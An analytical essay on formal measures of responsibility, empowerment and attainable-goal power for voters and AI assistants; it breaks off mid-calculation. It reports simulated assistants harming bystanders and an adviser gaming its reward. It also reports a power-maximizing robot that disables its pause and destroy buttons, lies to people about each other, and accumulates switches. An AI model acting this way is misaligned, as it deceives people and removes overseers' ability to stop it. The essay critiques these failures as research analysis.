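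Heitzig (who later helped to develop attainable-goal power) and Hiller refuse to assign probabilities to other people's free choices, because they don't want anyone to avoid responsibility by predicting that their own action will make no difference. Every voter is therefore as responsible after a poll forecasts a landslide for a terrible candidate as before it.

One of their measures is based on risk. Take a *scenario*, a full description of what everyone else will do, and let ω be the lowest probability of the bad outcome that the person can still achieve in it. Then

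risk of an action = the largest value, over all scenarios, of (ω after the action − ω before it).

A person's backward-looking responsibility is the sum of the risks they took. In one example, three councillors first choose by majority vote between a harmful plan and an acceptable amended version. If the harmful plan wins, they choose between it and another acceptable plan. One councillor votes for the harmful plan both times.

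The first vote has a risk of 1, because it would have been the councillor's only chance to stop the harmful plan if one colleague had supported the amendment and both had been ready to support the plan in the second round. The second vote also has a risk of 1, because the colleagues might have split. The total is 2, whatever the colleagues actually did. A councillor who opposed the plan both times scores 0.

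Heitzig and Hiller compare four measures. Two measure how much a choice raises the probability of the bad outcome, assuming either the best or the worst about everything outside the person's control. The *negligence* measure is the risk of an action minus the smallest risk the person could have taken. The table shows some of the conditions, or axioms, Heitzig and Hiller consider.

| Condition | Best case | Worst case | Risk | Negligence |
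|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without chance or unknowns, some person or group answers for every avoidable bad outcome | yes | no | yes | no |
| Everyone has a way to avoid responsibility | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A group is at least as responsible as any of its members | yes | no | no | no |
| Firing a gun that might be loaded counts fully, even if it was empty | no | yes | yes | yes |

No measure satisfies all four conditions. The third is harder to meet than it looks. If one councillor votes for a harmful plan and the other two reject it, that councillor has a risk of 1 but the council as a whole has a risk of 0, because the three together made sure the plan failed.

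The first two conditions conflict most clearly when two cars approach each other on a narrow road. The cars crash unless both drivers swerve to their own right or both to their own left, and neither driver can see in time what the other will do. Either choice has a risk of 1, so under the risk measure both drivers are fully responsible whatever they do, even if they pass safely. The negligence measure subtracts the unavoidable risk, which is also 1, so under it neither driver is responsible, even if they crash.

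Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, use the same example to prove that three reasonable requirements conflict. An action should score 0 if it was certain to prevent harm and every alternative was certain to cause it. It should score 1 if it was certain to cause harm and every alternative was certain to prevent it. And the same action should get the same score in situations that the person cannot tell apart. Suppose the first driver has already begun to swerve, but the second has not seen it. The second driver should score 0 for going right if the first went right, and 1 if the first went left. But the second driver cannot tell these situations apart, so the two scores should be equal. Hiller and colleagues would keep the requirement about knowledge and apply the other two only when the person can be certain of the consequences.

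Heitzig and Hiller don't think it matters much if no individual is responsible, as long as some group is. But they contradict themselves about whether the negligence measure guarantees that some group is responsible. They say in their list of results that it doesn't, and in their discussion that it does.

### Sharing responsibility

Hiller and colleagues also say shared responsibility can be useful as a sign that a system has backups in case one agent fails. Requiring two keys to launch a missile serves the same purpose. Heitzig and Hiller add that responsibility need not be a fixed amount to be divided among people. If two people shoot a third, each may deserve more than half the blame a lone killer would.

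Jiang and Naumov reply that having more people to blame isn't really an advantage, because each may leave the problem to the others. This *bystander effect* is a serious concern, but the theorems don't measure how much worse people behave when they share a veto. An institution could also tell each veto holder that they will be held fully responsible, as defendants are under joint and several liability. For decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse, that seems much better than removing a veto so that only one person can be blamed.

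### Answering without steering

Someone can be responsible for a result that others chose. Naumov and Tao give the example of a dean who could decide a matter alone but passes it to a three-person committee, which votes by secret ballot. By their test, the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides and none of its members is, even though only the members can affect the result once the dean has delegated.

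Responsibility under the risk measure can also differ from influence. Someone who votes for a harmful plan under majority rule has a responsibility of 1 whether there are three voters or about a million, but if the others vote by coin toss, that person's chance of being pivotal falls from 1/2 to about 0.0008. Responsibility and influence are equal if one ballot drawn at random decides the outcome. With three voters, voting for the harmful option then adds 1/3 to its probability, and the voter's responsibility by Heitzig and Hiller's measures is also 1/3.

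A member can also influence the result without being responsible for it. In the earlier procedure, where A chooses whether B or C will decide, this happens when A knows what both of them want. If B and C agree, A can't change the result. If they disagree, A picks the one who shares A's view. The outcome is therefore always the same as in an honest majority vote among the three, so A has as much influence as a voter with a Banzhaf measure of 1/2. But A is never counterfactually responsible, because A can't guarantee what B or C will do.

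An AI system that assigned cases to officials could be in A's position. Under Naumov and Tao's test, one official would always be responsible, with no gap and no diffusion, even if the system had chosen that official to get a particular answer. Under Braham and van Hees's test, A would also be responsible whenever B and C disagreed, provided the auditor knew what A had expected them to do.

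## A robot assistant and a bystander: influence measured in bits

Suppose a robot clears boxes out of one person's way in a small room, and some of the boxes then block someone else. There is no vote, and each person could end up in many places, so it makes little sense to ask who was pivotal. Researchers who study such cases usually measure influence in bits, with a quantity called *empowerment*.

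### How many bits an action carries

A bit is the amount of uncertainty in one fair coin toss. If an outcome S takes each possible value s with probability p(s), the uncertainty about it, or *entropy*, is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

This is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for an outcome that is certain. The *mutual information* between an action A and an outcome S is the average amount by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

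I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once someone knows the action.

Three voters, A, B and C, each toss a fair coin to vote yes or no, and the majority decides the outcome. Before anyone's vote is known, yes and no are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit. Learning that A voted yes raises the probability of a yes outcome to 3/4, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Learning that A voted no leaves the same amount. The mutual information between A's vote and the outcome is therefore 0.19 bits.

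That figure depends on how A happens to vote. If A always votes yes, learning A's vote tells nobody anything new, and the mutual information is zero. Engineers who study communication lines avoid this problem by asking how much a line could carry if the sender used it as well as possible. The answer is the *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information that any choice of probabilities for the action can produce:

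C = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treated an animal's actions as the signal sent through a channel and its later sensations as the message received, and defined the animal's empowerment as the capacity of that channel. They wanted one quantity to explain why bacteria do better near sugar, chimpanzees with high status, and people with money in the bank. They argued that the advantage in each case is having more options.

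Someone who can bring about any one of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits of empowerment, so a person in a lift that serves eight floors has 3 bits. In a survey also called *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe a maze where an agent can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. On a large open grid, such an agent can reach 61 squares in five moves, which gives it 5.9 bits. At the end of a long corridor it can reach only six, which gives it 2.6 bits.

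Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent can sense, so even a dictator has no empowerment over a decision whose results they never notice. Later work on AI assistants generally measures a person's influence over the state of the world instead of over their own sensations.

### The four test rules in bits

The table gives each voter's empowerment when the other two toss fair coins. The columns differ in what the voter knows before voting, and the last two average over what the voter might learn.

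| Rule | Voter | Knows neither other vote | Knows one | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | each | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Unanimity | each | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Dictatorship | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dictatorship | B or C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd-or-even | each | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When voters don't know the other votes, empowerment correctly gives them 0 bits under the odd-or-even rule, because a single vote leaves the odds unchanged. But if an analyst treats the other votes as known, every voter has 1 bit, the same as a dictator. When the other votes are known, a voter's own vote either decides the outcome, which counts as 1 bit, or makes no difference, so the last column is the Banzhaf measure. Salge and colleagues note that knowing more about the world can raise an agent's average empowerment but never lower it.

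An auditor therefore has to decide what each person knows about everyone else. Depending on that decision, a person's influence under the odd-or-even rule can be anything from 0 to 1 bit. The three bits in the last column can't all be available in the same ballot, because the outcome contains only one bit.

Adding up people's bits causes a different problem. With three voters, none of whom knows the others' votes, the total is 1 bit under dictatorship, 0.57 under majority rule and 0.43 under unanimity. An AI system told to maximize the total would choose the dictatorship. In a group of any size, if everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, the total can't exceed the information in the outcome, which is at most 1 bit, and a dictatorship reaches that limit.

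Empowerment also shrinks faster than the chance of being pivotal as the electorate grows. For small effects, the number of bits is roughly proportional to the square of how much a vote changes the probability of the outcome. Under majority rule, increasing the electorate from 101 voters to 10,001 divides each voter's chance of being pivotal by about ten, but divides their empowerment by about a hundred, from about 0.0046 bits to 0.000046.

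### Helping one person at another's expense

Du and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an AI assistant could help a person by increasing their empowerment, without working out what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) reports that the assistant used a substitute for capacity, based on the variety of final states the person could reach. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues trained an assistant to make a person's actions matter more for what happens later. Its reward came from comparing learned predictions of the future made with and without the person's latest action as an input.

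Work of this kind usually involved one assistant and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a *bystander*, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant is not trying to help. They use *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between a person's next few actions and the state of the world afterwards, given how everyone actually behaves. They add this up over time, giving later moments slightly less weight, and define

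bystander disempowerment = (bystander's total with a reference assistant) − (bystander's total with the trained assistant).

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if this number is positive.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which this must happen. Some of the assistant's actions increase the user's present and future empowerment but reduce the bystander's by at least δ, compared with what the reference assistant would do. A typical example is closing a narrow passage to the bystander while making things easier for the user. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, added up over time, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all other differences between the two assistants. If ηδ is greater than ε, the bystander loses overall. The theorem is nearly trivial, since losses that exceed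 gains always leave a net loss. But it gives a good reason to examine how often an assistant takes harmful opportunities, as well as how many the room contains.

### Four hundred small rooms

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built a set of simulated rooms called Disempower-Grid. Each room in the main experiment is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander are simulated people who follow a planned path to a goal square, and whenever one arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error. One version gets a reward for the user's empowerment, while the other tries to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither version gets any reward for how the bystander fares.

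They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

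Both ends of the 27–96 percent range come from the last row, where the two assistants have the same abilities and differ only in their objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. In the first two rows, the difference between the objectives was not statistically significant.

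Giving the assistant more ability sometimes reduced harm. When an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment could move any box from anywhere, its rate of harming the bystander fell from 56 to 31 percent, perhaps because it had more ways to help without getting in the bystander's way.

The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal square. Another arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. In a third room, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because that would not have helped the user.

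The result in that last case depends heavily on the reference assistant, which moved at random. It would probably have shifted the box eventually, so an assistant that left the box alone counted as disempowering the bystander. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander had lost no influence.

The rates are also less striking than they look. The definition counts any loss, however small. If the experiment applied this literally, an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would show a rate of about 50 percent. Most of the table's figures are near that, and two are well below it. Only the 96 percent is clear evidence of a systematic tendency to harm. The program that generated the layouts also put the user in a spot that boxes could easily hem in, so the rates are weak evidence about shared spaces where nobody needs rescuing.

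### Adding the bystander's bits

An obvious remedy is *joint empowerment*, which rewards the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested it on 110 further layouts in which each person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

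The user can be expected to end up somewhat worse off when two people compete for the same space, and that may well be justified. The more serious problem is that a sum ignores who has the bits. The total is the same whether the user has 3 bits and the bystander none or each has 1.5, and in the voting example it is higher under a dictator than under majority rule. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight, and note that there is no agreed way to choose the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

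### People who are easy to predict

Effective empowerment is zero for anyone whose actions are completely predictable. A dictator has an empowerment of 1 bit, because they could vote yes or no. If they always vote yes, their effective empowerment is 0 bits, and if they vote yes 90 percent of the time, it is 0.47 bits, although they control the outcome completely in both cases.

This matters because people who know what they want are often predictable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that someone who pursues a known goal in a fixed way generates no information, however successful they are. Their actions carry information only to an observer who doesn't know the goal. If there are four equally likely goals, a person with one fixed way of pursuing each can generate at most 2 bits, however much the room allows them to do. An assistant that tried to maximize effective empowerment would therefore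 have some reason to keep its user undecided.

The simulated people in Disempower-Grid have this problem. They are path planners, and a path planner's position and goal almost fully determine its next few moves, so by the definition both the user and the bystander should nearly always have close to zero bits. The experiment found larger values because it measured something else. The program tried each possible first move, let everyone move at random for the remaining two steps, and calculated how much the person's final position revealed about the first move.

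This is a better measure than the one in the definition, since it doesn't penalize people for being predictable. But it also replaces the trained assistant's next moves with random ones, so it reflects where the boxes and people are at each moment but not what the assistant is about to do. An assistant that always blocked a doorway just as the bystander arrived would look harmless until it had blocked the doorway.

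### The referee's coin

Mutual information can also be high for people who have no influence. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, an undated post under the name midco, describes a game in which a referee tosses a coin, everyone shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. Each player's shout perfectly predicts whether they win, so the mutual information between the shout and the outcome is 1 bit. But the coin alone decides who wins, so a player who shouted something else would not change the outcome.

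Using capacity instead of mutual information doesn't solve this by itself. An analyst who had only watched the game would find that players who shout "heads" always win and players who shout "tails" never do. The capacity calculated from those probabilities is also 1 bit.

The post solves this by taking the coin into account first. Once someone knows how the coin landed, the shout adds no information, so the players get no credit. This gives the right answer here but would fail for a dictator who decided by looking at the same coin. The dictator's vote also adds no information once the coin is known, yet a different vote would have changed the result.

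Measuring under intervention, where the analyst changes only the person's own action, handles both cases, as it did for a voter's effect. If a player shouts "heads" after the coin lands tails, everybody still loses, so the player has 0 bits. If the dictator votes against the coin, the outcome changes, so the dictator has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues define empowerment this way and warn that observed data are enough only if the action and the result have no common cause. Klyubin and colleagues had already noted that mutual information is symmetric and so can't show which of two things affects the other, whereas capacity is calculated assuming complete control over the action.

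An AI adviser could easily end up in the referee's position. Suppose it can predict which of two suppliers a company will choose, and it persuades each manager to recommend that supplier in advance. The recommendations would match the decision almost perfectly even if nobody read them. An adviser rewarded for this match could raise its score just by predicting well. To catch this, an auditor would need to change some recommendations at random and check whether the decisions changed too.

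### Influence in both directions

AI systems also influence the people who use them. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as the amount of information that flows from its observations to its actions. The measure is *directed information*, which counts only what earlier observations reveal about later actions beyond what the agent's past actions already reveal. If two agents interact only with each other, each one's actions are the other's observations, so each agent's empowerment equals the other's plasticity.

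Their example is a poker game between Alice and Bob. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can choose from, which increases her empowerment. The wider choice also gives Bob more to react to, which increases his potential plasticity.

When a person talks to an AI system, the number of bits flowing from the system's messages into the person's actions measures the system's influence on the person, also called the person's plasticity. Abel and colleagues prove a limit on the combined flow in both directions. If both sides send one of two symbols on each turn, the total can't exceed about 1 bit per turn. A person who is taking in as much as possible therefore can't influence the system at the same time, though the person can alternate between the two. People need some plasticity to learn anything, but an auditor could watch for a long-term shift in which a growing share of the information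 flows from the system to the person.

Predictable behavior is a problem here too. Abel and colleagues point out that an agent's plasticity is zero if its environment always responds the same way to the same history. An AI system whose replies were fully determined by the conversation so far would therefore appear to have no influence, even over a user who obeyed every reply. They suggest comparing how the agent would behave in a range of altered environments. For an AI adviser, an auditor could vary the advice and see whether the user acts differently.

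In larger groups, one agent's actions can drown out another's. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, model this by treating everyone else's actions as interference on an agent's channel. They simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic cord, each trying to maximize its own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When the motors were about equally strong, both could get upright, though each usually had fewer bits of empowerment than a pendulum that dominated its partner. When one pendulum worked to increase the other's empowerment instead of its own, a pendulum too weak to get upright by itself could often do so.

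Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn the same way as their neighbors. As the flock lined up, average empowerment fell. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams heading in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 where everyone worked to empower a single leader, the leader's empowerment rose and it moved against the rest, while the others gave up their freedom to choose a direction.

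When agents in the flock line up, each has less control over its direction, and its bits fall. But bits may also fall when people act alike because they have talked something over and agreed. An assistant that protected everyone's bits might therefore discourage agreement.

The assistant might also keep people apart. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found that interacting with an unpredictable agent reduces one's own empowerment, so an agent that maximizes empowerment learns to keep its distance. This helps avoid collisions, but it also gives an assistant a reason to steer its user away from unpredictable people, or to make those people more predictable.

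### Nine bits of useless switches

Even a correct measurement of someone's influence in bits doesn't show whether that influence is useful. Klyubin and colleagues accepted this from the beginning. An animal that can make a flash of light in the dark gains empowerment if it can see the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues turn this into an example in which an assistant makes the wrong choice. A person has three moves and might want any one of four things, and the assistant can activate one of two control panels. The first has seven switches, and on each move the person can flip one or none. That gives eight options, or 3 bits, per move and 9 bits in total, but the switches do nothing the person could want. The second panel lets the person get any one of the four things on any one of the three moves, or get nothing, so there are 13 possible histories, or only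 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would activate the useless switches, and the person could get none of the four things. Adding more switches could widen the gap without limit.

A long menu has a similar effect, since each doubling of its length adds one bit. A pension scheme with 1,024 funds offers 10 bits of choice and one with four funds offers 2, even if the longer list leaves most employees too confused to choose. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), an anonymous paper from a research competition, gives more extreme examples for the related method of counting reachable states. A million new ways to make yourself suffer would count as a gain, as would a vast number of ways to rearrange the sand in a desert. The paper also points out that someone holding a Rubik's cube can in principle reach any arrangement but may have no idea how. Chaotic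 systems pose the same problem, because small nudges lead to many different futures and nobody can aim for a particular one.

Capacity assumes that a person knows what every action does. If someone secretly swapped the labels on two buttons, the capacity would stay the same, because a person who knew about the swap could press the other button, but anyone who didn't know would get the wrong result every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that measuring how much an outcome reveals about a person's goals has the same weakness. In their example, a person wants one of two things and gets it 90 percent of the time. An observer who sees only the outcome learns, on average, 0.9 bits about which one the person wanted. After a swap, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

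The best defense of counting bits is that people often don't know what they will want later. Salge and colleagues point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and they see empowerment as a stand-in for being prepared. This argument is reasonable for an animal or a robot choosing where to go next, where most options have some use. It is much less safe when an AI system designs the options and is rewarded for their number. The anonymous competition paper proposes instead measuring how well a person would do at each of many goals they might turn out to have. Heitzig and Potham also base their measure on goals, because capacity doesn't account for them.

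## An AI told to raise everyone's power: counting attainable goals

A simulated person stands in a small room where a locked door blocks access to some of the squares. A robot in the room can fetch the key, but it doesn't know where the person wants to go. In an experiment from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the robot learned to get the key, unlock the door and move out of the way in all five training runs. Its reward depended only on how many squares the person could reach and how reliably, and every open square counted as a possible goal.

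Heitzig and Potham propose a reward of this kind as the sole objective of an AI system that deals with many people. They build it in stages, from one person's chance of attaining one goal to everyone's power over the whole future.

### One person's power

A goal in their model is a set of states of the world that would satisfy the person. The robot has a list of goals that a person might have, and no beliefs about which of them the person actually has. For each goal, it uses its model of human behavior, mistakes included, to estimate how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried. Each step of delay multiplies the chance by a discount slightly below 1. If C is the discounted chance of attaining a goal, the person's power in bits is

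I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. Someone who can attain any one of k goals at once and for certain has log₂ k bits, the same as their empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from axioms.

| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| Power depends only on the chances, not on which goal has which chance. Raising any chance raises power. Unreachable goals don't count. A goal with the same chance in two situations doesn't affect which one ranks higher. | A sum with one term for each goal |
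| Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. | Terms that grow faster and faster as the chance rises |
| Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which situation ranks higher. | Terms of the form C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power over two unrelated matters adds up. | A logarithm |

The requirement in the second row gives extra weight to certainty. Suppose Ann can choose between two sure results, while Ben can choose between two coin tosses whose four possible results are all different. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, Ann still has 1 bit, but the squares of Ben's four chances of one half add up to 4 × 1/4 = 1, which gives him 0 bits.

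The axioms leave some choices open. Those for the chance of attaining a goal allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they simply picked the easiest. They choose ζ = 2 by an argument from symmetry. With two possible outcomes, a person who can choose either has 1 bit. If the outcome is fixed, the person has 0 bits, which they interpret as nobody having any power. If a coin toss decides, the person has 1 − ζ bits, which they interpret as nature having all the power. They want this case to mirror the first and score −1, so ζ must be 2. This is a rather weak reason for a choice that matters a great deal when people vote.

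Heitzig and Potham also compare their measure with empowerment. If a person makes a single choice and each result is a separate goal, a perfectly rational person's power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as their empowerment. This may not hold if the person makes mistakes, because mistakes reduce power but not empowerment, which is calculated as if people used their options perfectly. The two measures can also rank situations differently when nobody makes mistakes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations in each and found an average rank correlation of only 0.58 between empowerment and a quantity that rises with attainable-goal power. Every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so useless switches can't explain the difference.

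### Everyone's power, now and later

The joint empowerment that Yang and colleagues tested is a plain sum, which ignores who has the bits. Heitzig and Potham instead calculate the total as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) is a positive number that controls how much extra weight the weakest get. With ξ = 1, the total is 0.5 if two people have 1.5 bits each, and −0.17 if one of them has all 3.

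Again, anonymity and independence require a sum with one term for each person. Three further requirements determine the shape of the terms. Delaying everyone equally must not change any ranking, adding a person with unlimited power must not change the total, and shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total. A designer can replace the last requirement with the demand that some losses to one person be too large for any gain to another to offset.

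With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one loses it, no gain for the other can restore the total. With ξ = 3, even unlimited gains for seven other people would not make up for that loss. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may seem extreme, and defend it on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights.

Under this formula, every additional person lowers the total unless their power is infinite. One person with 1 bit of power gives a total of 1, two such people give 0, and four give −1. The model fixes the list of people, so the robot can't improve its score by taking someone off it. But a system that planned across generations and added people to the list as they were born would have a reason to discourage births. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings, as they do in theories of welfare.

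The last stage combines totals from different times and different possible futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ × 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ].

Here Pₜ is the total power t steps from now, γ is the robot's own discount, and E is the average over possible futures. A larger η (eta) gives more weight to times when people have little power, and a larger ρ (rho) does the same for futures in which they have little. For both times and futures, the axioms allow three kinds of formula, and Heitzig and Potham choose the cautious kind, which favors power that is steady over time and less uncertain.

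The robot chooses its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, rather than always taking the top one, because the measure or the model behind it might be wrong. In the experiment with the key, an action worth one bit more than another was eventually 32 times as likely. This caution also has a drawback, since a robot that acts partly at random will occasionally do something it has calculated to be terrible.

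### Menus, confirmations and promises

Counting attainable goals gives the robot a reason to keep menus short. Suppose each option on a menu satisfies a different goal, and a person is e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. The best number of options is then (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

Someone who picks the wrong one of two options about 5 percent of the time has a β of about 3, so with ζ = 2 the best menu has 19 options. For this person, a pension scheme with four funds is worth 1.6 bits and one with 19 funds is worth 2.4. The scheme with 1,024 funds, which had 10 bits of empowerment, is worth −1.4. But someone who errs only 0.1 percent of the time has a β of about 7, and their best menu has nearly 1,100 options. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* suggests that people's error rates typically lie between these two, so the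 best menu size depends heavily on the robot's estimate of the person's error rate.

Mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the person wants one of two tasks done, gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and loses 1 percent of the value with each step of delay. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting the right task is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts again whenever the answers don't match, the chance rises to 0.964. Asking twice gives 0.958, so the robot asks once. The 2025 paper had the robot ask twice because its formula left out the delay in the final, successful round.

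The robot also gains by making binding promises. Suppose it can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot labels one button for each task and commits to the labels, a rational person can get either task and has 1 bit of power. If it just does A without asking, the person has 0 bits. If it secretly decides what each button does, the person has to guess and has −1 bit. Empowerment would be 1 bit with or without the labels. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that with one perfectly rational person, the robot can't do better than to commit in advance to what it would have done anyway, since the person can then plan around it.

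### Pausing and destroying the robot

In Heitzig and Potham's model, whether such a robot lets a person pause it depends on how much time it expects to spend paused. A pause button gives the person one more goal they can attain, but pausing the robot takes away its help. In one simulation, the person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. A working pause button raises these numbers to 101 and 91. The robot leaves the button enabled as long as it expects to be paused less than about one-eleventh of the time.

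This limit depends on how useful the robot thinks it is. Suppose it believes that without its help, the person could attain only 10 goals instead of 90. With ξ and η both 1, the same formula makes it disable the button if it expects to be paused more than about one step in 800.

The robot is much less willing to be destroyed than to be paused, because people would lose its help for good. In the case with 100 and 90 goals, a robot that expects to be paused 5 percent of the time disables the destroy button unless the chance of someone pressing it at each step is below about one in 1,200.

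Heitzig and Potham hope that *corrigibility*, meaning that people can correct or stop the system, will emerge from the objective without being added separately. These numbers make that hope look doubtful. People most need to stop a robot when its model of the world is wrong, and a robot that greatly overestimates its own usefulness is the one most likely to disable the button. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan for a small chance that it will become corrupt and start working against people. That should make the button more valuable to it, but the designers would have to set that chance instead of letting the robot estimate it.

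### Side effects the designers expect

Heitzig and Potham admit that the robot might deceive people about one another. In the 2025 paper's example, two people each have one goal and choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| Choices | Chance that each attains their goal |
|---|---|
| Both defect | 1/6 each |
| One defects, one cooperates | 1 for the defector, 1/3 for the cooperator |
| Both cooperate | 3/4 each |

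Each person can cooperate or defect, and does better by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do. If both have correct beliefs, one defects and the other cooperates. But if the robot persuades each that the other will defect, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the lie raises total power from −3.3 bits to −1.8 bits.

Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for differences between people's beliefs about each other and its own predictions. They also say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. This defense is circular because it uses the measure to judge whether the measure is right. Someone who learned about the lie could reasonably feel that the robot had taken a choice away from them.

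The robot might also gain more power than the people it serves. The 2025 paper describes a series of boxes full of switches. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and the robot can read the rest. The robot gives people the switches they can use and keeps the others, because handing those over would only delay the next box. It therefore ends up with most of the switches, even though acquiring them isn't its goal.

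Another problem is that someone must choose the list of goals, and the score depends on that choice. Someone who can paint a fence in any of eight shades has 3 bits of power if the list includes each shade as a goal, and 0 if the only goal is that the fence is painted. Heitzig and Potham warn that a poor choice of goals could lead to "wishful thinking", and describe a version in which every possible state of the world is a goal. Nobody has to choose a list in that version, but someone must still decide how finely to describe the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, say a further manuscript studies how a system could exploit the choice of goals. They do not claim that attainable-goal power is a safe objective by itself.

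People also don't always want more power. Someone who spends their savings on a year of travel will have fewer options when they get home, and may be right to go. A robot that values only people's power has a reason to stop them. It may also have a reason to make people care more about keeping their options open, if this makes them better at attaining most of the goals on its list.

Heitzig and Potham promised a companion paper that would estimate the measure in larger settings and test it, but as of early December 2026 the paper does not seem to have appeared. They have also called for thorough independent attempts to find faults in the approach, and few have been made so far. Yang and colleagues' results for bystanders are independent, but they concern empowerment rather than this measure.

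### Attaining a result by voting

Applying the measure to a single vote requires a few assumptions. Each voter has two possible goals, a yes outcome and a no outcome, and always votes whichever way makes their goal more likely. There is no delay. Heitzig and Potham average over other people's possible goals, so if each of the others is equally likely to want yes or no, they vote as if by coin toss. The scores below are calculated from these assumptions, not taken from their papers.

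With ζ = 1, the result is closely related to the Banzhaf measure. A voter who wants a yes gets it with the probability of a yes outcome after a yes vote. A voter who wants a no gets it with 1 minus the probability of a yes outcome after a no vote. These two chances add up to 1 plus the voter's *effect*, the amount by which voting yes instead of no raises the chance of a yes. Under a monotone rule the effect equals the Banzhaf measure β, so

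power = log₂(1 + β).

This gives 0.58 bits under majority rule with three voters, 0.32 under unanimity, 1 for a dictator and 0 for the dictator's subjects. Under the odd-or-even rule the effect is 0, so each voter has 0 bits, although the Banzhaf measure is 1. Attainable-goal power avoids this, the Banzhaf measure's worst mistake. It also declines more slowly than empowerment as the electorate grows. With 101 voters deciding by majority, each has 0.11 bits of power but only 0.0046 bits of empowerment.

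However, the axioms require ζ to be above 1. The next table uses the recommended value of 2.

| Rule, three voters | Voter | Chance of a yes, if wanted | Chance of a no, if wanted | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | each | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.17 |
| Unanimity | each | 1/4 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Dictatorship | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dictatorship | B or C | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Odd-or-even | each | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |

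With ξ = 1, the total across the three voters is −1.42 under majority rule, −1.50 under unanimity, −2.17 under dictatorship and −2.58 under the odd-or-even rule. This ranking is sensible, because the dictator's full bit doesn't make up for what B and C lack, and the odd-or-even rule comes last. None of the earlier measures that depend on who is pivotal would rank that rule last.

### Why vetoes overtake majority rule

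With five voters, the order changes. Under majority rule, a voter gets their way if at least two of the other four happen to agree, which has a probability of 11/16. Under unanimity, a voter who wants a no is certain to get it, but one who wants a yes gets it only 1 time in 16. The scores are

- majority: log₂(2 × (11/16)²) = log₂ 0.945 = −0.08
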